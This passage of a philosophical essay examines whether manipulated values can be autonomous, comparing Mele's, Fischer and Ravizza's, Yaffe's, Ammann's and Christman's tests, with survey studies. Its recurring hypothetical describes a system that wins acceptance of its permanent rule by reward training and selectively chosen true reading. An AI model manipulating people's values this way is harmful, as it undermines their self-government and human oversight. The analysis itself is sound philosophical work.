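McKenna also imagines Suzie Instant, a psychologically healthy woman whom someone created this morning and who is indistinguishable from a normal thirty-year-old. In the version Cyr uses, she is an exact duplicate of Ann, with false memories of years of philosophy, and she stays late to review a manuscript. Unlike Beth, she matches Ann completely, so her case meets step 1 of the argument without adjustment.

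McKenna thinks it reasonable to hold that Suzie acts freely if Ann does, because Suzie reasons as well as Ann, cares about the same things and has no trace of an earlier self for her values to conflict with. He then sees no good reason to judge Beth differently from Suzie, since both found themselves with values that someone else had chosen. In his 2012 defence of nonhistorical views, he explains the remaining unease by saying that Ann is responsible for more things than Beth. Both are responsible for staying late, but only Ann may also be responsible for the character that led her to do so. McKenna does not commit himself to structuralism, which he concedes "comes with a considerable cost", but he claims that historicists have not yet refuted it.

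Historicists disagree about Suzie. Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that a person should at some time have taken responsibility for the way she makes decisions, partly by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as a fair target for praise and blame. Suzie has had no time to do this, so on their theory she is not responsible. Mele accepts that instant agents who can give up any of their values at will could be free. McKenna objects that no real adult can do this, so such agents are not duplicates of people like us. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers reply that their historical requirement applies only to agents who have a history.

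There is a reason for Haji and Cuypers's restriction, though it can look ad hoc. The brainwashers overrode Beth's own view of how to live, whereas Suzie never had a view to override. We might say that Suzie's values are hers because they belong to no one else, while Beth's new values displaced ones she had already made her own. But the restriction then gives opposite verdicts on two women who are alike in every present respect and whose values were both designed by someone else. A structuralist will suspect that we feel sorry for Beth's loss and mistake that feeling for a fact about what she now wants.

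### Designing a person from birth

Mele's zygote case involves no loss of earlier values. A goddess, Diana, lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Using her complete knowledge of the present and the laws, she creates a zygote in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring about the event. Ernie grows up in the normal way, and Diana never intervenes again.

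A historicist can say that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities to assess and revise her values. Diana could not have bypassed Ernie's, because he did not yet exist. As he grew up, he used those capacities as much as anyone else in his universe does. De Marco and Cyr conclude that views based on bypassing can't distinguish Ernie from an ordinary person there, although they expect many readers to feel that he is not responsible.

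The historicist could add a rule that values don't count when somebody planned them. That would disqualify Ernie, but it would leave Natalie responsible, since nobody planned the storm. The historicist could instead accept that Ernie is as free as his neighbours, which would mean that a goddess can fix someone's whole life in advance without making him any less autonomous. Mele thinks that philosophers who believe freedom is possible in a universe like Ernie's should accept this, and McKenna finds it much less jarring to call Ernie free than to call Beth free.

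The difference between Sally and Ernie matters for the Shaped population too. A woman who was forty when the system began already had values it could displace, while her granddaughter, who grew up under it, had none. But the granddaughter isn't quite like Ernie either, because the system kept influencing her as her capacities developed, and it may have bypassed them.

### How ordinary people judge manipulated agents

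Step 3 rests heavily on intuition, so several researchers have tested whether people without philosophical training share that intuition. Sripada recruited 240 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read about Bill, who hates Mrs White, kills her after careful thought and wholeheartedly endorses what he did. They also read about Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who planned to raise an orphan to kill Mrs White. Half of the participants read that Dr Z secretly raised Bill from infancy according to the plan. The other half read that a different family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs White by pure chance.

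Ninety-one percent of those who read that Dr Z did not raise Bill agreed that Bill killed of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr Z did raise him. This gap of 55 percentage points looks like strong support for the historicist.

Sripada suspected that readers had not imagined two versions of Bill who differed only in their pasts. He therefore also asked them whether Bill had acted on false information or in ignorance of right and wrong, and whether the killing reflected who Bill was deep down. People who thought Bill was misinformed or morally ignorant, or that the killing did not reflect his deep self, tended to deny that he had free will. In a statistical model of the answers, these two sets of beliefs accounted for 82% of the effect of the story's ending, and the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant. On this reading, people judged manipulated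 Bill unfree because they thought his mind was damaged, and a structural test can take such damage into account.

In a second study, 120 people read the version in which Dr Z raised Bill, and were also told that Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White and was not acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66% agreed that he acted of his own free will, which cuts the gap with the unmanipulated Bill from 55 points to 25. Much of the original reaction seems to have come from what readers assumed about Bill's present state. Sripada attributes the remaining gap to readers who still thought the killing did not reflect the real Bill.

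But Sripada's questions about the real Bill may not measure present attitudes alone. A reader could agree that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and that Dr. Z constrains him to act against what he wants deep down, because of what she had learned about Bill's past, without detecting any conflict in his mind. Sripada would then count her historical judgement as evidence for a structural one.

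In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson makes a related criticism and reports new data. He concludes that manipulation affects judgements of free will and responsibility mostly because people think factors beyond the agent's control ultimately explain the action, rather than because they worry about his deep self. That belief also largely accounts for their doubts about whether the action reflects who he really is. Sripada's model cannot rule this out, because Sripada assigned the endings at random but measured people's beliefs about Bill's mind rather than varying them. His study therefore doesn't establish whether those beliefs caused the judgements about free will or the other way round.

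Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, ran three experiments using cases like Sweet Sally's. In one comparison, about 96% of participants held Sally responsible when nobody had manipulated her, and about 33% did when psychologists had. About 94% and 33%, respectively, agreed that she deserved punishment. Doubts about her free will explained the drop, but doubts about whether she was still the same person did not. Taylor and Maranges conclude that people's ordinary judgments of responsibility depend to some extent on the agent's history. However, the two Sallys were not perfect duplicates, because the manipulated one had worked to make herself good before the manipulation, while the other had become cruel. Participants may have been responding partly to those earlier efforts.

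These results show that people other than historicists share the intuition. Surveys are also a useful check on philosophers, who, as Björnsson notes, may see in a case what their theories lead them to expect. But a third of the participants held the manipulated Sally responsible, and the majority's disagreement cannot show that they were mistaken. Most of the questions were also about free will, control, responsibility and punishment, and someone could call Bill responsible while thinking that his hatred of Mrs White was never autonomous.

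It is also uncertain how far intuitions about such extreme cases apply to milder influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips and flattery, from the "global" manipulation in these stories, which reprogrammes all or most of a person's mind. Of these cases, Bill's upbringing is the most like the Shaped population's, and a few sentences about his education and state of mind reversed the majority verdict on him.

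## Tests that look at how a value was acquired

Anyone who thinks the past matters to autonomy still has to say which pasts discredit a value. Negative tests rule out certain causes, while positive tests require a certain step in acquiring the value. Suzie Instant, who has no past, will usually pass the negative tests and fail the positive ones.

Negative and positive tests also place the burden of proof differently. An investigator using a negative test treats a value as the person's own until she finds a disqualifying cause. Under a positive test, she must first find the qualifying step, which for most people happened long ago and left no record.

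### Mele's negative test

Mele set out his negative test in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), and Weimer quotes its main clauses. If a value fails the test, the person is "compelled" to have it, in a special sense that Mele defines in steps.

The first step is to ask whether the person acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. These capacities, which can be fairly modest, include the abilities to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with values after informed, critical reflection. A friend who argues a woman into giving up meat engages these capacities, while a hypnotist who secretly makes her disgusted by meat bypasses them.

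Next, one asks whether she can now shed the value. Someone is practically unable to shed a value when her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions that would let her drop it, and those conditions aren't going to arise otherwise. Mele's example is a devoted father who cannot uproot his love for his children. He might have a decisive reason to try if CIA agents convinced him that they would destroy his children's lives unless he did, but he can't put himself in that position and nobody is about to do it for him.

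A value has to meet both conditions to count as compelled. The woman's disgust doesn't count if she could get over it by trying a few meals. The father's love doesn't count either if it developed through capacities he was using at the time.

The last test is whether she arranged the bypassing herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes can own the resulting aversion, although her reasoning played no part in producing it. Mele allows another exception if the person has, or once had, attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, unless those attitudes are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing she didn't ask for. So if the hypnotist's victim had loved animals all her life, her new disgust could still be her own.

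Weimer objects that Alice's unwanted craving for heroin passes Mele's test because it came from her own careful decision and so isn't compelled. Discrediting every value that a person can't shed would fix this, but it would be too strict. Martin Luther couldn't give up his convictions when he reportedly declared "Here I stand; I can do no other", yet they still seem to have been his own.

Mele had earlier proposed that an unsheddable value is a problem only if the person rationally judges it best to be rid of it. Weimer thinks this is too weak, and imagines an addict with exceptional willpower who could quit if she ever judged that she should. Her addiction stops her from thinking about the question at all. He therefore also requires that a person be disposed and able to review a value rationally when unexpected evidence calls for it. Suppose that, the night before his hearing, someone had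 shown Luther good evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages he relied on. If Luther couldn't take this in, we would begin to doubt that he was in charge of his convictions. (The real Luther reportedly offered to retract if Scripture or clear reason convinced him.)

Weimer's addition seems right, but it concerns present abilities, so it can't distinguish between the two populations in a matched pair. It could show that both had lost the ability to respond to bad news about the arrangement.

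Mele's later condition on responsibility is much narrower than his test of autonomy. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets it out, a person is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following hold:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed them.
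- As a result, she is either unable to do otherwise, in the way that Luther was, or able to only because of other values that the bypassing gave her.

Sweet Sally, who woke up with a killer's values, meets these conditions, but someone whose values shifted over ten years doesn't, even if all of the shift bypassed her reasoning. Mele has a good reason for being so restrictive, because small influences bypass people's judgement all the time, and if every one of them counted as an excuse, almost everybody would be excused. But a patient manipulator can gradually give someone the same killer's values, and that person wouldn't meet the conditions.

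### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, defend a positive test of responsibility that can be adapted to autonomy. The test applies to the "mechanism", or process, that leads to what a person does, such as ordinary practical reasoning. The mechanism has to respond to reasons at least moderately well, and it has to be the person's own. It becomes her own when she takes responsibility for it, partly by coming to see herself as a fair target for praise and blame.

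Fischer and Ravizza defend this requirement by arguing that responsibility involves a kind of engagement which some people lack. A sailor who knows that his rudder is broken becomes passive about where his boat goes. An addict who takes the drug because he knows that resisting is futile may be passive in the same way. Fischer and Ravizza extend the point to Phil, a philosopher in one of Mele's examples, who has concluded that nobody is really responsible for anything. Phil still deliberates and cares about other people, but they accept that he is not a fit target for resentment or gratitude, because he doesn't regard himself as one. They admit that this is among the most contentious parts of their view. It seems odd that a person could escape responsibility by accepting a philosophical argument.

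The test does better with Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her the opposite view and higher-order desires that favour it. Mary would change her mind again if she recognised a good reason to, so her new mechanism responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold that she isn't responsible for acting on this mechanism because she hasn't yet taken responsibility for it. Bratman, discussing a similar case, replies that we can criticise the surgeon and still think the surgeon has produced a responsible agent.

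They allow that Mary could become responsible later, perhaps soon after the surgery, and say this "might involve" her finding out about the operation and accepting the result. If she has to find out, secret manipulation remains disqualifying for as long as it stays secret. If she doesn't, she may only have to keep seeing herself as a fair target while she acts on her new opinions, and within a few weeks everything the surgeon implanted could count as hers under the test.

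The test also depends on when a change in someone's values gives her a new mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no well-developed theory of this and rely on what seems natural. They think it tolerably clear that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs were implanted by direct manipulation. Their hardest comparison is between Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, and Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists have implanted a strong urge to hit her friend. They think Fred's mechanism is his own and Judith's isn't, because his phobia presumably developed in a more ordinary way. They call this distinction subtle, and it gives little guidance about someone whose habits of judgement changed slowly through years of training.

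### Childhood

Both tests have trouble with small children. Nobody can bypass a newborn's capacity to assess values, since she doesn't have one. So any value that parents instil early enough, even by terror, would pass Mele's test if the test is taken literally. Fischer and Ravizza's test has a similar problem, because a girl whose parents praise and scold her will normally come to see herself as a fair target for both, whether her parents are tolerant or fanatical.

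Yet most people think it matters how someone grew up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Watson's 1987 discussion of Robert Harris, who callously murdered two boys. Watson quoted a newspaper's account of the crime and then one of Harris's life, which consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and youth detention. Watson took a structural view seriously at the time, but he stressed how much the second account changes readers' judgements of Harris.

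According to Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers try to supply what the tests lack by starting from a person's evaluative scheme. This scheme is made up of her standards for judging reasons, her long-term goals, her principles for deliberating and the motivation to act on all of these. A child has an initial scheme, which develops into an evolved one if things go well. Until then, other people may interfere to the extent that they help her become a psychologically healthy and autonomous adult. Afterwards, they may interfere only if her own scheme initiated the change or allows it after the right kind of deliberation. A father can therefore make his four-year-old share her toys without asking whether she approves of becoming generous, but he couldn't use the same justification for secretly conditioning her to be generous when she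 is thirty.

On this view, education and indoctrination can teach the same thing. Suppose two mothers raise their sons to believe that stealing is wrong. One answers her son's questions and lets him argue for exceptions, while the other punishes her son until he stops asking. Both boys grow up honest, but only one has learned to reconsider what his mother told him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose work Taylor treats as the background to the theory, calls this the habit of critical self-revision. Feinberg says that parents, teachers or peers must implant the habit early and that the child then strengthens it by using it, so he doesn't object to implanting as such.

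Defining a good upbringing as one that leads to autonomy risks circularity when autonomy itself depends on a good upbringing. Haji and Cuypers can avoid this by describing what a good upbringing should produce without referring to autonomy, for instance an adult who can question what she learned as a child. But that is a present ability, and two adults who have it equally would both seem to have had an adequate upbringing. For values acquired in childhood, the historical test is then close to a structural one. It could still count an act of indoctrination as a defect even if the child later overcame it, although it is unclear why this should count against her adult values.

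### Influence that works through reasons

A manipulator can influence people's conclusions by controlling the information they receive, without interfering with how they reason about it. For example, a town might be about to vote on building a bridge, and its only newspaper might print every true story about bridges that went over budget and none about bridges that helped a town. The readers could think carefully about what they have read and vote against the bridge.

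The editor didn't bypass his readers' capacities in any obvious way. Someone could argue that he did, because Mele's capacities include *informed* reflection and the editor kept his readers uninformed. But people everywhere lack information relevant to their views. If that were enough to discredit a value, the test would also discredit the values of readers who had missed the good news about bridges by accident, along with nearly all political opinions. The editor's influence also passes Fischer and Ravizza's test, since reading a slanted newspaper is nothing like having a surgeon implant one's premises.

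Gideon Yaffe's account of indoctrination seems to fit the case better. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes his example of a captor who confines someone to a dark room from an early age to make him too docile ever to threaten a monarch. Another man grows up in the same conditions through misfortune and becomes just as docile. Yaffe thinks that only the captive's freedom has suffered in the way distinctive of manipulation, because his captor was tracking how he developed and would have intervened if he had begun to turn out differently. Nobody would have intervened with the other man, so more lives were open to him, even though the two men ended up the same.

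In the bridge example, we would therefore want to know what the editor did when readers began to favour the bridge. They had little chance of reaching a view other than his if he responded each time with more stories about overruns, and a better chance if he kept a fixed slant regardless of their opinions. Yaffe doesn't think that tracking requires an intention, so an automatic system that adjusts what people read could also track them.

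Not all tracking is objectionable, however. A mathematics teacher also intervenes whenever a pupil strays from the belief that seven eights are fifty-six. The difference may be that she would stop correcting him if he showed her she was wrong, whereas the captor would have continued whatever the monarch's merits. To work as a test of autonomy, Yaffe's idea probably needs to be restricted to tracking that would continue regardless of what good reasons supported.

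De Marco and Cyr raise two further problems. First, a neuroscientist might monitor a man's brain, ready to make him choose in a certain way, but never intervene because the man chooses that way by himself. Fewer lives are open to the man, but he still seems responsible, so Yaffe needs to require that the manipulator actually intervened. Second, a manipulator can make someone less free without standing by afterward. The psychologists who remade Sally could have died as soon as they finished, and nobody would think that made her freer.

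### Whether there has to be a manipulator

De Marco and Cyr call Yaffe's view and several others manipulator-focused. On these views, a person is less responsible because she was subject to another agent's will. Robyn Repko Waller holds that she deserves less praise or blame if someone else effectively intended her to act as she did and intervened to bring it about. Herdova lists features that make a person someone else's tool. For example, the other person may covertly ensure that she acts in certain ways and have an interest in her doing so. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look for the earlier event that best predicts the action across a range of circumstances. On their view, she isn't the source of the action if someone else's decision predicts it better than her own does.

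These views can explain what might be wrong with Ernie, but they imply that Natalie is still responsible for what she did after the storm. Their defenders are often happy with that result.

De Marco and Cyr make this harder to accept by describing manipulators whose plans go wrong. In one case, psychologists with the wrong address remake Sally instead of a woman called Hallie. Sally then kills her neighbour, which nobody but Sally intended, so Waller's condition doesn't reduce her responsibility. In another, an unskilled beginner at surgery turns the gentle Nelida into a killer by luck. His later attempts kill most of his patients and leave one obsessed with petting penguins. His decision was such an unreliable cause of the killing that Deery and Nahmias would have to treat Nelida's own decision as its source. It is hard to believe that Sally's responsibility depends on whether the psychologists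 had the right address, or Nelida's on how competent her surgeon was. On a bypassing view, the verdict is the same for all of these women because they were all changed in the same kind of way.

Waller's condition also covers ordinary influence. It implies that if a friend suggests that Carl eat a chocolate bar and he does, he deserves slightly less blame for eating it. Waller accepts that the reduction may be tiny, but De Marco and Cyr object that she cannot explain why Ernie's blame should be reduced more.

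Xiaofei Liu defends the manipulator-focused side with a case in which random radio signals, from a machine that nobody designed or controls, shape the character of a man named Plum. Plum reasons like an ordinary person and commits a murder. Liu thinks that a bypassing theorist who excuses Plum must also excuse everyone else in a world where earlier events fix what people do, and that a theorist who holds him responsible must also hold manipulated people responsible. De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals did. If they suddenly reversed values that Plum had held for years, he has been through something that ordinary people haven't, and the theorist can excuse him without excusing them. If they only gave him a mild urge now and then, the theorist could treat him as Mele treats Carl and hold him responsible.

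A storm can displace the values a woman has worked out for herself as thoroughly as a surgeon can, so a value can fail to be hers even if nobody manipulated her. But when nothing has bypassed people's capacities, as with the readers of the slanted newspaper, it seems to matter whether someone was steering them. One could therefore discredit a value if it arose through bypassing or if someone kept the person on course towards it. This combined test is less tidy than either view, but there is no obvious reason why self-government should fail in only one way. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has to accept some counterintuitive result. The combined test would still imply that Natalie is unfree, and its defenders would have to decide what to do about Ernie.

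### Being able to stop or redirect the change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann examines how AI systems affect human values. She argues that whether a change in a person's values is legitimate depends on how it came about, regardless of whether the new values are good. She proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it.

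She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he falls asleep, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members appreciate it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that selects what a user sees next, supplies a stream of videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley is obsessed with jazz and reading books about it.

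Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, the company's revenue probably influenced the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes did, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But this is all far milder than what the cult did to Elsa.

Mele asks whether a person can shed a value they already hold, whereas Ammann asks whether they could have turned away from it while it was forming. Daniel may now be unable to stop loving jazz, but he could have given up in the second week. Ammann's question seems better suited to deep attachments, which people often can't undo and wouldn't want to. Her criterion can also be met to different degrees, so she doesn't have to decide whether Finley's capacities were bypassed or merely influenced.

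A person can meet one part of the criterion without the other, though. Finley could have stopped the change by closing the app on any evening, but did very little to direct it. A woman who decides to have a child directs herself towards becoming a devoted parent, but after the birth she can't easily halt the process. Being able to stop a change is also of little use to someone who hasn't noticed it. If Finley thought of the videos as a way to pass the time, being able to close the app gave Finley hardly any control over a change in values.

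Ammann describes the proposal as a starting point, far from a comprehensive account. She wants to test it on parenting and education, which will be difficult because small children don't direct their upbringing and can't stop it. She also accepts that her criterion would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful.

Ammann treats preventing legitimate changes in values as a separate risk from causing illegitimate ones. The captor in Yaffe's example did both, since he made his captive docile and would have stopped him from becoming anything else.

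### Two routes into the Shaped population

Suppose the system used two methods to win over the 90 in every 100 people in the Shaped population who welcome its permanent rule. It trained 40 of them by rewarding them whenever they approved, until approval became automatic. It persuaded the other 50 by choosing what they read. Everything they read was true, and they reasoned about it well.

The training bypassed the capacities of the 40, but on Mele's test this discredits their approval only if they can't shed it. Whether they can depends on their present psychology, so the answer must be the same for their counterparts in the Open population. If both groups can shed their approval, both pass. If neither can, the 40 fail and their counterparts pass, because only the 40 came to approve through bypassing.

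Mele's exceptions then reduce the number. None of the 40 asked for the training, but perhaps 15 had always admired strong central authority, which could support their identification with the arrangement and would leave 25. If a general wish for safety were also enough support, there might be nobody left, so Mele's test can discredit any of the 40 only if the earlier attitude has to support the new one quite specifically.

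On Mele's condition for responsibility, none of the 40 has an excuse if the training took years. Fischer and Ravizza's verdict depends on whether people must know about the training before they can take responsibility for the habits it gave them. Someone might also argue that the 40 have recovered by now. Taylor adopts the philosopher Sarah Buss's idea that a manipulated person can form a new identity and govern herself again, and adds that she must evaluate her new values using those the manipulation left intact. On this view, a man who kept his old distrust of officials can use it to reassess his approval, while a neighbour whose basic commitments the system replaced may have no basis for doing so.

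The 50 who received selected reasons pass Mele's test, and they pass Fischer and Ravizza's if they took responsibility for their ordinary reasoning, as most adults have. Ammann's criterion gives a mixed result, since they could have looked for other reading but had little reason to think they needed to. Yaffe's idea gives the clearest grounds for doubt. If the system changed a woman's reading whenever she began to have reservations, and would have done so however good they were, it kept her heading toward one conclusion. Nobody did this to people in the Open population, who changed sides in both directions. If the system chose a reading list at the start and never adjusted it, her case is closer to that of the bridge voters whose editor ignored public opinion.

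A real system would probably use both routes on the same people. It could train someone to distrust critics and then show her accurate reports of what the critics said. She would have seen the opposing arguments but rejected them by a standard the training gave her.

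## Tests that ask whether people would accept the history once they knew it

Mele, Fischer and Ravizza specify in advance which histories discredit a value, while Christman leaves more of that decision to the person who holds it. He proposes a disclosure test, a historical test that depends on whether people would still accept a value after learning how they acquired it. Suppose two brothers receive identical treatment at a harsh military academy. One is grateful for the discipline it gave him, while the other spends years trying to get rid of it. On a disclosure test, the discipline can belong to the grateful brother and be alien to the other.

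### Christman's test of 1991

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set in *Autonomy and Personal History*. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. She did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
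3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Few people watch their own desires form, so the hypothetical half of the first condition usually applies. A woman who unknowingly picked up her grandfather's love of gardening passes if she would have let that happen had she noticed.

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) defines attending to a desire's development as having available a reasonably full account of the reasoning or causes behind it, and resisting that development as being moved to try to counteract them. If the desire came from a new belief, the person can review her reasons for the belief. Other desires have causes but no reasons. Christman's example is his own wish to sleep, which comes from too little sleep and coffee wearing off. No amount of information would stop him being tired, and because he would rather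 go on working, he counts the wish as not autonomous.

The second condition is meant to prevent a regress like the one that troubled Frankfurt. If a person must have chosen to accept a process, that choice would depend on an earlier choice, and so on. Christman requires only that certain factors, such as drugs or emotional stress, be absent, so there is no further choice to examine. He makes an exception for people who autonomously chose to expose themselves to such factors. A woman could decide, with a clear head, to take a drug that will leave her unable to question what she hears at a religious ceremony, and the convictions she forms there could still be her own.

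The rationality condition requires only that a person's beliefs and desires not openly contradict one another. The beliefs need not be true or even well supported. The bridge voters whose newspaper printed only stories about overruns could easily meet this condition. They might fail the first condition, though, because many of them would have resisted the editor's influence had they known how he chose his stories. This is an advantage over Mele's test, which the voters pass.

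Christman's main example is a woman whose culture forcefully taught her to be a humble companion to her husband, however unhappy or abused she was. She moves to a country full of opportunities but turns them all down. Her husband tells her she can leave whenever she likes, but she wants to stay. Only her own desires restrain her. Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing never let her reflect on her emerging values in light of reasonable alternatives.

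He also compares two contented people who cannot leave. A slave's chains have made him stop wanting to leave. A Tibetan monk has meditated in one room for years and will never want to leave it when someone chains the door. The chains do not constrain the monk, because he lost the desire to leave before they were there. They still constrain the slave, because he could not have resisted the process that removed his desire, and presumably would have if he could.

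### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

All three of Christman's conditions concern how a desire develops, so once a desire meets them, it always will. Mele's counterexample is Alice, an addiction specialist. As Weimer explains, Christman's original model would count her craving for heroin as autonomous for as long as she had it.

Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too, and Mele calls this "a step in a promising direction". Alice would not meet this requirement, because her craving openly conflicts with her judgement that she should be rid of it.

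But not every conflict undermines autonomy. Christman discussed a sprinter who can't help lunging forward when the gun fires. He held that her run is free unless the urge overcomes other desires to stop. Mele imagines that a shout from the crowd gives her a brief, weak desire not to start. Pranksters have shouted at her before, so she has a considered policy of ignoring shouts unless she can see something in her way. She runs, and Mele can't see how merely having the contrary desire makes her less autonomous. It might be different if she judged it best not to run and couldn't stop herself. A requirement of present rationality should therefore apply only to conflicts with a person's considered judgement, not to passing ones.

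In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extends the model beyond desires to values, character traits and other psychological states. He also admits that two problems remain.

One objection is that the test depends on what would have happened if the person had reflected, which "could be affected by any number of irrelevant and accidental factors". Suppose a man gradually took up his neighbour's politics. If he had stopped to think about this in March, he would have been happy with it, but in April he would have resisted because the two of them were quarrelling over a fence. Under the test, his politics are his own if we imagine him reflecting in March but not if we imagine him reflecting in April, which is hard to believe.

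The other is that people can love something they acquired but hate how they acquired it. Christman writes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques of his "crotchety old teacher". If he would have resisted the lessons, his love of playing fails the 1991 test, which seems the wrong result.

### From resistance to alienation

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges the limits of his original wording and revises the test. It now depends on how the person would regard the trait in light of its history, rather than how he regards the history itself. He might think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how he turned out, so the piano player passes the revised test.

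A revolutionary might be devoted to her cause only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, she fails the test, and her autonomy is in doubt even while she is unaware of what happened.

In Christman's sense, a person is alienated from a trait when she feels bad about it, feels constricted by it as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Avoiding alienation is much easier than achieving Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, because a person can accept her inner tensions with some irony and no enthusiasm. Christman also requires that people be able to alter any trait they are alienated from. This requirement excludes Alice but not Luther, who had no wish to give up his convictions.

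The fullest version is in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes. It applies to a person's basic values and commitments, and it has five parts:

- She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the value.
- She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
- The verdict depends on what would happen if she reflected on it critically, at length and in a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of its history.
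- After doing so, she would not feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
- No factors that distort reflection constrain this imagined reflection.

Requiring sustained reflection in varied conditions addresses the accidents that Christman worried about in 1993. The man with the neighbour's politics would now have to reject them on many occasions, and one quarrel wouldn't be enough. This doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, since somebody has to decide which conditions count and how often a person may waver.

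The history also has to be "adequately described", a phrase that was already in Christman's 2007 article "Autonomy, History, and the Subject of Justice". Someone could truthfully tell a member of the Shaped population either that the system helped her see what was good about the arrangement or that it rewarded her for approving until approval became automatic. She might accept the first account and recoil from the second, so the result of the test can depend on how the history is described.

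Quante objects that Christman moves between "alienation" and "deep alienation". If any alienation disqualifies a value, the test is about as demanding as the wholeheartedness Christman wanted to avoid. If only deep alienation does, which Quante takes to be the more charitable reading, the test is too weak, because a person can be seriously at odds with a value without being torn apart by it. Killmister raises an opposite worry, that some alienation belongs to the person. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, she argues that theories based on endorsement, including those that require only non-alienation, have trouble with this "authentic alienation". For example, a comedian might loathe his anxiety and still be hard to imagine without it.

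Reflecting on a commitment can also damage it. Christman imagines someone announcing at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, and private doubts can weaken a person's own commitments in the same way. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue, but because he is married, he reflects and persuades himself that he feels only friendly concern, which alienates him from the love that is more truly his. A person's judgment of her own history may be just as unreliable.

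### Why the later test is a hybrid

Let s again stand for a person's present attitudes and capacities, and let h be the history of one of her values. A structural test considers only s, while on Mele's test some facts in h count against the value whatever she thinks of them. Christman's later test has the form

V = J_s(h),

where J_s is the judgement that a person with attitudes s would reach about the value after undistorted reflection on h. The history is the input, but the person's present judgement gives the verdict.

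Two women with the same s and different histories can therefore get different verdicts. Suppose the woman in the Open population learns in detail how thirty years of argument led to her view, and her counterpart in the Shaped population learns about the rewards and the training. If their shared standards would lead them to reject a view produced by that kind of training, only the Shaped woman fails. If not, both pass despite their different histories. Weimer expects matched pairs to be a problem for the test, because a person's present mental structure determines her response.

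The 1991 test was less exposed to this problem because it depended on whether the person resisted, or would have resisted, while the desire was developing. When the dean's brainwashers started on Beth, she still had her old values and would surely have resisted. Under the later test, Beth reflects after the brainwashing has changed her values. She might be appalled, but she might also decide that she loves philosophy and is glad that somebody intervened. Christman solved the problem of the piano teacher by letting people accept what an unwelcome process gave them, but the same rule can allow the results of successful brainwashing to count as autonomous.

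Christman argues for relying on the person's own judgement. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, he writes that for any process said to subvert autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For her, the process expresses self-government, so it would be wrong to call the result non-autonomous. This is persuasive about a smoker who hires a hypnotist, but not about someone who wants the process only because it made her want it, since the argument works only if her wanting it is already autonomous.

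Christman accepts much of the psychological evidence that people misjudge their own motives, for instance by welcoming ideas that fit how they already see themselves and finding flaws in evidence that doesn't flatter them. Yet he calls the later test "purely subjective" and denies that it requires accurate self-knowledge. He also has a political reason for this. In his view, political power is legitimate only if citizens can endorse it from their own point of view, so each must be allowed to speak for herself even when she is wrong about what moves her. This is a good reason to count a misled woman's vote, but a weaker reason to conclude that nobody manufactured her endorsement, because that depends partly on what caused it, and she may be wrong about that too.

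### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) also uses disclosure, but to examine what explains a value. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Deciding for oneself requires that a person would judge her commitments valuable if she reflected on them, and that this reflection be independent. Colburn argues that a commitment lacks independence when its explanation is covert, meaning that it would not explain the commitment if it were not hidden from her.

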